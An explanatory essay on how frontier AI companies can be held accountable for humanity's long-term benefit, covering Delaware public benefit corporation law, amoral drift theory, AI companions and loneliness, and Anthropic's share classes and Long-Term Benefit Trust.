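# Holding frontier AI companies accountable for humanity's long-term flourishing

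## What it means to hold a company to account for the long run

A frontier AI company trains AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. All three say their purpose is to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI wants to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state, gives its public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026.

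The companies with these missions have different legal forms. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, describes Google's parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. Anthropic is also a PBC, and a trust elects some of its directors. Most of the people these missions are meant to benefit have no contract with any of the companies, own no shares in them and have no say over who runs them.

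### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives "accountability" a narrower meaning than its frequent use as a word of general praise, and researchers on AI governance have since adopted it. Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. A company that publishes a long safety report is therefore not yet accountable for the report's contents. Nor is one that consults the public before a launch, because consultation comes before the decision and involves no judgement on it afterwards.

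Accountability also depends on who is entitled to judge. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those affected by their decisions. World Bank officials can thus feel closely supervised because they report to the states that empowered them, while campaigners call the bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. Company law follows the delegation model, since directors answer to the shareholders who put in the capital. A mission to benefit humanity implies the participation model, but the mission statement itself gives humanity no forum for holding the company to account.

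Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, argued that any claim about accountability comes down to six linked questions. For a company's promise about the long run, five are enough:

1. Who can demand an answer from the company?
2. By what standard do they judge it?
3. With what information?
4. With what consequence for the company or its directors?
5. Does the arrangement still bind decades later?

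Each of these five needs an answer, however good the answers to the other four are. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in products built on language models, likewise requires every element on its own list to be present for an accountability relation to exist.

Accountability can make conduct worse when the people judging it are badly informed. Gersen and Stephenson, in *Over-Accountability*, analyse cases in which a fully rational but imperfectly informed public rewards the bad action and punishes the good one. An agent who wants to keep the job then has a reason to choose the bad action. For instance, trustees who saw only launch dates and revenue might dismiss an executive who had held back a model for sound reasons they could not check.

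The durability of an accountability arrangement matters a great deal when promises run over decades, and the record of public bodies with long horizons is discouraging. González-Ricoy describes two cases in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with authority to delay legislation that might harm them, and discontinued the office after one term. Hungary's commissioner, created in 2008, could suspend administrative orders and seek action from the Constitutional Court, until the country downgraded the post in 2012. A company's internal arrangement has less legal backing than these state offices had.

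### Why long-run outcomes are harder to answer for than an injury

If a car's brakes fail and the driver breaks a leg, a court can hear the case within a few years because there is a victim, a date, a defective part and a manufacturer. If two decades of talking to AI companions left a whole population slightly worse at making friends, the case would be much harder to bring, because the harm would have no single victim or date.

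The most obvious difference is the delay. By the time anyone could measure the effect, the executives who chose the design would have retired, and the company might no longer exist. Grant and Keohane stress that accountability works after the fact. It shapes conduct in advance only because people anticipate sanctions, so it has little influence on people who expect to leave before any sanction arrives.

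The harm is also spread so thinly that no single person would have lost enough to justify a lawsuit, even if the total loss were enormous. It has many causes, including several companies' models, phones, schools, housing and work, and there is no agreed way to say what share belongs to one firm. Finally, part of the loss would fall on people not yet born, who cannot vote, sue or switch to another company. Philosophers dispute whether we can owe anything to people whose existence depends on choices we make now. González-Ricoy sets that puzzle aside and asks what we would owe them if we owe them anything, which is the more useful question for designing institutions.

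Economists would call most of this an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others and is missing from its accounts. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the frontier AI company Anthropic, points out that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over price and terms, while the general public has no way to charge for the costs it bears or pay for the benefits it receives. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grow, and it thinks AI's externalities may be larger than any before.

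Decision-makers can neglect long-run benefits in the same way as long-run harms. González-Ricoy cites an estimate that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children yields $12.20 in long-term social gains, after discounting those gains at 5% a year. A politician who funds preschool now may leave office before the gains appear. A company whose product made people healthier in 2050 would have a similar difficulty, since most of the gain would go to others.

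One way around the delay is to judge a company's present conduct instead of its distant results. Some governments use trust funds and earmarked taxes to tie revenue to a long-term purpose, and they typically break that purpose into near-term targets so that journalists and voters can see a deviation when it happens. A company could bind itself to similar targets. This works only to the extent that meeting the targets advances the long-term goal, which is hard to establish when the goal is as broad as the benefit of humanity.

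### Preventing catastrophe and promoting flourishing

"Long-term benefit" covers two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to prevent catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a great many people. The other is to promote flourishing, meaning that people's lives go well as a whole, in health, relationships, purpose, freedom and security. A company could succeed completely at preventing catastrophe and still leave people lonelier and less free.

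Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists protecting against bad outcomes and realising good ones as separate needs, under the heading "Hold light and shade". When Anthropic explains its trust, though, it says that special governance is needed because of the potential for extreme events. It does not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions, where it finds that public benefit and commercial success mostly coincide. This arrangement is better suited to preventing catastrophe than to promoting flourishing, because whether a chatbot encourages its users to lean on it or to manage without it depends on a long series of ordinary product decisions.

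Theories of justice between generations divide in a similar way. Sufficientarians hold that each generation must leave its successors the conditions for some minimum standard of living. They usually define the minimum by objective needs, so nobody has to guess what people in a century will want. González-Ricoy thinks this is the right account of duties to people not yet born, but that today's children also have a claim to equality. Critics reply that we owe future people more than the minimum, because it would be wrong not to greatly improve their lives if we could do so with little sacrifice.

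Preventing catastrophe resembles the sufficientarian's minimum. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a mass-casualty attack is a disaster, and failures to prevent one tend to be visible. Much of flourishing lies above that minimum, where people disagree about what a good life contains and whether a company should decide. An arrangement can therefore hold a company to account for safety without addressing its effect on flourishing, and critics who call that arrangement a failure may want it to serve a different purpose. Mashaw observed more generally that many disputes about accountability turn out to be disputes about what an institution is for.

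### What directors owe in an ordinary company

A corporation's board of directors appoints its senior managers and makes or approves its largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Shareholder primacy is the view that this duty means serving shareholders' financial interests. American lawyers have argued over it since at least 1932, when Merrick Dodd and Adolf Berle debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whose interests corporate managers should serve as trustees. The economist Milton Friedman defended the pursuit of profit in a 1970 essay. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that shareholders care about more than money, and that a company can sometimes prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone can clean it up later, for example by not burning coal.

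In practice, boards appear primarily to pursue value for their shareholders, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. It cites Hart and Zingales for the point that directors believe they have a duty to maximise that value. Directors also have incentives to do so, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, as Anthropic notes, and companies often pay them in shares.

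Directors do have discretion to act otherwise. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. The board of an ordinary company can therefore delay a risky product and defend the delay as good for the firm's reputation, but the rule does not require such restraint.

Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites the sale of Twitter. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

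Google DeepMind's mission falls under this ordinary regime because Alphabet's legal form does not include a public benefit. Google made a similar statement when it printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share listing, but the motto was not legally binding.

### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must identify at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. This frees directors from the position Gadinis describes. CNA reports that a Delaware judge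 ruled in 2026 that a PBC up for sale does not have to take the highest reasonable price.

The duty to balance is weaker than it sounds. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people named in the mission cannot claim that the board has wronged them. Directors satisfy their duty to shareholders and the company if a decision is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is the business judgment rule in statutory form, and it protects boards that regularly favour profit as well as boards that regularly favour the mission. By default, if directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance, that failure also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the sections of Delaware law that govern directors' exposure to damages. A company could write a stricter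 rule into its certificate.

Shareholders get a statement at least every two years. It must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the statute sets no test for either. A company may report more often, publish the statement or seek third-party certification, but the law requires none of these. No independent auditor has to check whether the company has served its mission.

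Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold enough stock, alone or together. They need 2% of the shares or, if the PBC is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in market value. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for practitioners, confirms this reading, though summaries often leave out that the dollar figure applies only to listed companies. For those companies, the dollar test is easier to meet once the company's market value exceeds $100 million.

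The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a news report from October 2026, said Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. At that price, 2% of the shares would cost $30 billion, so listing would cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 15,000, to $2 million. Pension funds could easily meet that threshold, and so could a well-funded campaign group that bought shares for the purpose. They would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved the board's decision. A worker who lost a job to the company's models could not bring the claim without buying shares.

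Anthropic similarly concluded that its status as a public benefit corporation permits directors to balance public interests against profit but leaves them directly accountable only to shareholders.

The statute also does little to keep a mission in place. The act the Delaware General Assembly originally passed had a section on amendments to the certificate and gave objecting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. In the current Delaware Code, that section deals only with mergers involving nonprofits, and the subchapter requires no special vote to rewrite or drop a public benefit. Companies do rewrite their public benefits; the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found from copies of Anthropic's certificates that the 2021 version promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and that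 the phrase about long-term benefit came later.

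## The case that nobody can hold AI developers to their promises

Delaware law allows a public benefit corporation to put its mission ahead of profit, but gives very few people the power to make it do so. Some legal scholars think the problem isn't limited to Delaware's statute. In 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita pointed out that a company could free its board from investors' control and still have nobody to make sure the board kept to the mission. He asked who has good reasons, economic incentives and effective power to hold the board to it.

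The pessimistic answer, the gap argument, runs as follows:

1. The choices of frontier AI developers shape long-run outcomes for society.
2. Most of the people who will live with those outcomes have no vote in the company, no contract that covers the outcomes and no legal claim.
3. The people who do have power over the company gain when it moves fast.
4. So nobody has both the motive and the means to enforce the mission.

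Under current law, the public has no vote and no claim, though a legislature could change that. Users and employees have contracts with AI companies, but these cover a subscription or a salary, and it would be hard to write one that covered the mission. Tallarita notes that a donor could ban particular deals, such as selling the lab's assets to for-profit firms. But no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire, when to dismiss one, or how to weigh safety against revenue in a case nobody foresaw. Musk's lawsuit relied on a commitment to develop the technology "for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the board to decide when it applies.

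AI developers' influence on the long-term future is already partly visible. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release because the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic also picked the companies that would help fix them. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, objected in Persuasion (2026) that one company had made this decision alone. Any claim that such choices will still shape society in 2050 is a prediction.

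The claim about speed is also a prediction about how people respond to incentives, and some evidence supports it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company with bills of that size needs revenue soon. But its investors would also lose heavily if an accident led governments to shut the industry down, so they have a financial reason to worry about catastrophe. They have no similar reason to worry about a slow loss of friendship or freedom, so the gap is wider for flourishing than for safety.

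Even if all this is right, governments can still step in, so it doesn't follow that nobody can hold AI developers to their promises. Tallarita accepts this, and Board Agenda (2023) quotes his view that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". The gap argument is most convincing as a claim about what companies and private parties can do under present law.

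### Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift

Companies can gradually lose their social commitments under market pressure. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) called this process amoral drift and showed that it can happen even when most shareholders care about the harm a company does.

In their model, a company chooses between a clean plan and a dirty one. The dirty plan earns more profit, but the harm it does to people outside the company is greater than the extra profit. Each shareholder gives that harm some weight, from zero for someone who ignores it to one for someone who minds it as much as losing their own money. However, shareholders count only the harm that their own decision brings about, because they don't feel responsible for the rest.

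Here is an invented example. A million people each own one share in a company with a clean plan. A bidder offers every holder $10 more than the share is worth, and intends to switch to a dirty plan that will do $30 million of damage to other people. One holder gives the damage half weight. With so many other holders, though, she has only a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. The damage she counts against the sale is therefore:

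½ × $30,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $1.50

Ten dollars is more than $1.50, so she sells. Other holders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even though many of them dislike the result. The bidder can add to the pressure by threatening to buy out holdouts at a lower price.

Now suppose the company puts the bid to a ballot. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their vote will decide the result, because that is the only case in which it matters. They also assume that a holder feels responsible for damage in proportion to her stake, here one millionth of the company:

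½ × $30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $15

Because $15 is more than $10, the same holder votes no. In general, a holder votes for the clean plan if the weight she gives the damage is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage. In this example the threshold is one third, and the bid fails if more than half the holders give the damage a weight above that.

The two calculations treat responsibility slightly differently, but this does not affect the result. The $1.50 figure assumes that the seller counts the whole $30 million of damage when she sells. If she counted only her own share, as she does in the ballot and in Hart and Zingales's equations, the figure would fall to a tiny fraction of a cent and she would sell even more readily.

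Directors who expect such a bid have a reason to adopt the dirty plan themselves before someone replaces them. The pressure to adopt a clean plan is much weaker. Hart and Zingales imagine a company that makes $150 and does $60 of damage, but could make $100 and do none. A buyer who wanted to clean it up would have to pay its owners at least $150 for a business that would then earn $100.

Hart and Zingales thought takeovers had become less of a threat by 2017. American boards can use a defence called a poison pill, which effectively forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and Delaware courts have made it hard for bidders to threaten shareholders with a lower price. They expected drift to persist to the extent that directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise share value. Their result also depends on how people think about morality. A Kantian who asks whether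 everyone could act as she does might refuse to sell, however small her influence. But economists do observe free-riding, which suggests that most people don't reason this way.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) suggests that shareholders should vote on what a company does. In its model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares or boycotting products does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. When most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, but neither generally produces the best outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic instead reduced shareholders' power over their boards, on the theory that shareholders were the main danger to the mission.

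### Employees and suppliers as a source of drift

Tallarita (2023) was the first to apply the concept of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. He wrote it just after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. He said that someone could perhaps design a structure that prevents drift completely, but that no corporate planner had yet done so.

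He gave two reasons, according to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell. The first is that people can leave. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, which would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders or taking on the restrictions in its charter. The second is that investors want profits. A company that ruled out profits completely would raise less money than a rival with vaguer documents, so those drafting them have little reason to close every loophole.

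*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, makes a larger change to the theory. Hart and Zingales had in mind a listed company with many small shareholders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with few. The chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees or suppliers who have power over a company because they have a large financial interest in it and it cannot easily do without them. A company can carry on when an unhappy ordinary shareholder sells, but it may be unable to make its product if its researchers leave together or the firm that runs its servers withdraws.

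OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that an employee share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the staff's holdings had nearly tripled in value. While Altman was out, outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking their own stakes down to zero. Microsoft had leverage through its computers as well as its money. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

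New companies pay staff in shares because they have little cash and need people who are hard to hire, so the problem is hard to avoid. The chapter discusses giving staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and these awards typically pay out after three years. A researcher whose work causes harm in twenty years would have received the shares long before, and few recruits would accept a twenty-year wait. The chapter also discusses loans that a company need not repay if it meets social goals, and loans that turn into shares if it abandons those goals. Both could raise cash to pay staff without making them shareholders, but only if enough investors accept a lower return for the sake of the mission.

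The superstakeholder thesis explains the OpenAI episode well, but that episode is also most of the evidence for it, and the chapter presents its account of what happened only as speculation. Employees who threatened to resign may have been protecting their shares, but they could have made the same threat because they trusted Altman and thought the board had behaved badly.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, so holding equity does not necessarily make people push for faster development.

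The employees did not ask their own companies to stop alone. They are like the holder in the invented example, who would vote against the bid but sells when the decision is hers. A researcher can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still see no point in resigning, since her employer would replace her and its rivals would carry on. Executives describe the same difficulty. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that they were converging on the view that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk starting one by itself. Anthropic's Jack Clark told CNN, according to Quartz (2026), that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal.

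Clark's comparison needs some correction. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow its own work but cannot slow the others. Hart and Zingales describe a similar case, in which one of two competing companies has chosen a cheap and dirty technology. If the other stays clean, it may lose the whole market, and the damage happens anyway. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that a rival would otherwise do, but they do not answer. A developer that says yes can justify almost any pace by pointing at its competitors.

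### Who could stop a slow loss of friendship

Suppose that AI companions, chatbots that people use for company and emotional support, gradually displace friendships over twenty years. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but early evidence suggests it could.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up more intense use spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being, though the associations were small. The second survey measured companion use and time with other people at the same point, so having less company may have led people to use the chatbot more.

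A randomised trial gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot. Mood and general well-being did not measurably change. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, and 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about AI companions specifically.

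Other studies find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which companions reduced loneliness compared with no intervention and made students feel closer to their university. On the evidence so far, AI may displace a modest amount of human contact on average, but nobody has measured the effect over decades. Even a modest average effect would be a serious loss across a whole population, and it is unclear who could act on it.

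Shareholders have power over the company, but the harm would not appear in its accounts, and a product that takes up more of people's evenings may well earn more. In a PBC, those able to sue over how the board balances competing interests would have little chance of winning against a popular product. A shareholder vote seems more promising in theory, but Hart and Zingales note that American rules have let companies exclude proposals about "ordinary business" since 1954, with a disputed exception for significant policy questions. A company could argue that its chatbot's personality is ordinary business.

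Zhao and colleagues' follow-up suggests that few customers would leave, though they are free to. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone without AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the others, and they said they were using it less. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People who aren't customers can also be harmed. If someone talks to a chatbot instead of ringing a friend, the friend loses something too but can't cancel the subscription.

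A court could do little about a harm with no single victim, date or cause. Researchers detected a small average effect by comparing two groups of about 300 people, but no individual can make that comparison with her own life.

Employees would probably be the first to see the pattern in the company's data, and they are hard to replace. But when harm builds slowly, they have no obvious moment to refuse to work, and their shares gain value as use grows. Their public warnings so far have mostly concerned speed and catastrophe, and loneliness has not prompted anything similar. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, stayed, though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

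That leaves regulators, whose job is to act for the public and who could, with the right law, require studies or restrict a design. Guirado argues in Persuasion that the United States has no meaningful federal regulation of AI. Twenty-seven states passed 73 AI laws in 2025, but that December President Trump issued an executive order against "excessive state regulation". Political institutions are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, add that regulators know less than the companies do, may come to serve the industry's interests, and can lose companies to other countries.

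The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), classes a Stanford finding about AI companions as psychological harm. Regulators can read such entries, but an entry does not oblige a company to respond or change anything.

So regulators are the only group in this example that could have both the motive and the means. Their main obstacles, a lack of legal authority and political support, are serious, but a legislature could remove them. Shareholders, customers and claimants in court would face much the same difficulties under most plausible laws, because the harm is hard to see and falls largely on other people.

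### Whether reputation can fill the gap

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that companies have to behave well to keep their customers, recruits and good name, which is sometimes true. Hart and Zingales mention Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and claimed that Delaware law obliged him to. They think he could easily have kept the price down by citing the damage to the company's reputation, which did turn out to be disastrous. But Shkreli's decision was sudden, easy to understand and tied to one man's name, and a gradual decline in friendship would be none of these.

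Pollution is a closer comparison, since most of its victims are not the polluter's customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. If customers and business partners had also punished the companies, the loss in value should have been clearly larger. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

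These results suggest that polluters pay for their conduct mainly when the law requires it. The violations had also been detected and announced, which made damage to reputation more likely, so a diffuse harm with no clear breach of law would probably cost a company even less. Unlike polluters, AI companies depend on a few thousand researchers who have many other job offers, and some of these researchers care a great deal about the mission. They are the strongest support for the reply, but their record is mixed. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, published in The Flaw, recounts that former OpenAI employees filed a court brief urging a judge to take the constraints of the company's nonprofit form seriously. OpenAI completed its restructuring anyway.

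Better evidence against the gap argument comes from companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark. The foundations' boards choose their own successors and have no shareholders to sue them for neglecting their duties, so if the gap argument were right, many of these companies should have strayed from their missions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that they generally perform as well financially as ordinary companies, often with less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social performance is scarcer, but suggests they do at least as well as other companies. Drift is therefore not inevitable, even where outsiders have little power to enforce the mission.

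An AI company may not be able to copy them. A brewery that grows steadily out of its own profits can ignore impatient investors, but a frontier AI company has to keep raising money and persuading its researchers to stay. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect for-profit rivals to have an advantage in both, and warn that a nonprofit lab may have to become more like those rivals to compete.

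## How Anthropic and OpenAI say they bind themselves to their missions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to combine a guardian like the Danish foundations with raising far more money than any brewery has needed. Each company has given a body other than its investors the power to choose most or all of its directors. Such a body is a mission guardian because it is part of the company's structure and can put the stated mission above investors' wishes. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that was once the whole of OpenAI.

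The companies' case for these guardians starts from a weakness in PBC law, under which directors who give up profit for the mission may lose their seats if investors choose the board. Directors chosen by someone else can turn down a profitable release and keep their jobs. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, warned of choices that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned it might delay or abandon commercial opportunities. Investors who bought shares after reading these warnings would find it hard to complain later that the company had misled them.

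Companies can also act faster than legislators. A board can meet on the day a problem appears, while a new law may take years. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, it didn't have to wait for Congress to decide what counts as too dangerous. The episode is weaker evidence for the value of guardians, since executives who already want to hold a model back don't need a trust to make them do it.

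Anthropic's willingness to give up profit also has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company was playing down both the danger of its technology and the costs it would bear for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier model development only if the whole industry does.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

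Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). Most companies have one kind of share, which gives its owner both a vote and a claim on profits. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes that separate these two rights.

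| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share; 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
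| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters; 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Buyers of Class A shares therefore get a financial stake but very little power. Anthropic warns them that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

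Anthropic's largest suppliers hold non-voting Class N shares, which convert to voting Class A shares only when the suppliers sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic's share structure protects it from pressure by shareholders, but the suppliers whose computers it rents can influence it without votes. Rijo found in the same filings that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has also promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Anthropic would still owe this money if its board wanted to slow down.

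### How seven founders control the general vote

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and their co-founders Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The number of votes attached to the share changes so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. If investors hold 10 billion Class A votes, for instance, the Class F share carries:

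10 billion × 0.501/0.499 ≈ 10.04 billion votes

If Anthropic then sold another 5 billion Class A shares, the figure would rise to about 15.06 billion, so the company can keep raising money without weakening the founders' control.

Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors without the founders' support. This blocks the kind of takeover that leads to amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's model.

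Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides most questions. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. If one founder left and the other six split evenly, ordinary shareholders would therefore decide.

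The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder, including some stock options, for a total of 1.7 billion. That appears to be about a tenth of the company, since Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of it. If the founders voted these shares together with the Class F share, they would have roughly 55% or more of the general vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares that two charities own, according to Rijo.

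At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion each. So although the founders are insulated from other investors, their wealth still depends on the share price, and Anthropic's case for giving them control rests on their character and stated beliefs. Anthropic's arrangements for the trustees, by contrast, are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

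### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023, at the close of a funding round, and planned for the trust's power over the board to grow in stages. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a version of the certificate that set the final stage for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company passed that sum long ago. The trust can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

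Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The group looked to thezvi like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That might suit a mission as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity, but trustees without a technical background would depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

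Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as the boards of Danish foundations do. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

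The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, though it can choose directors who might. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and they receive advance notice of a few important steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the certificate in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

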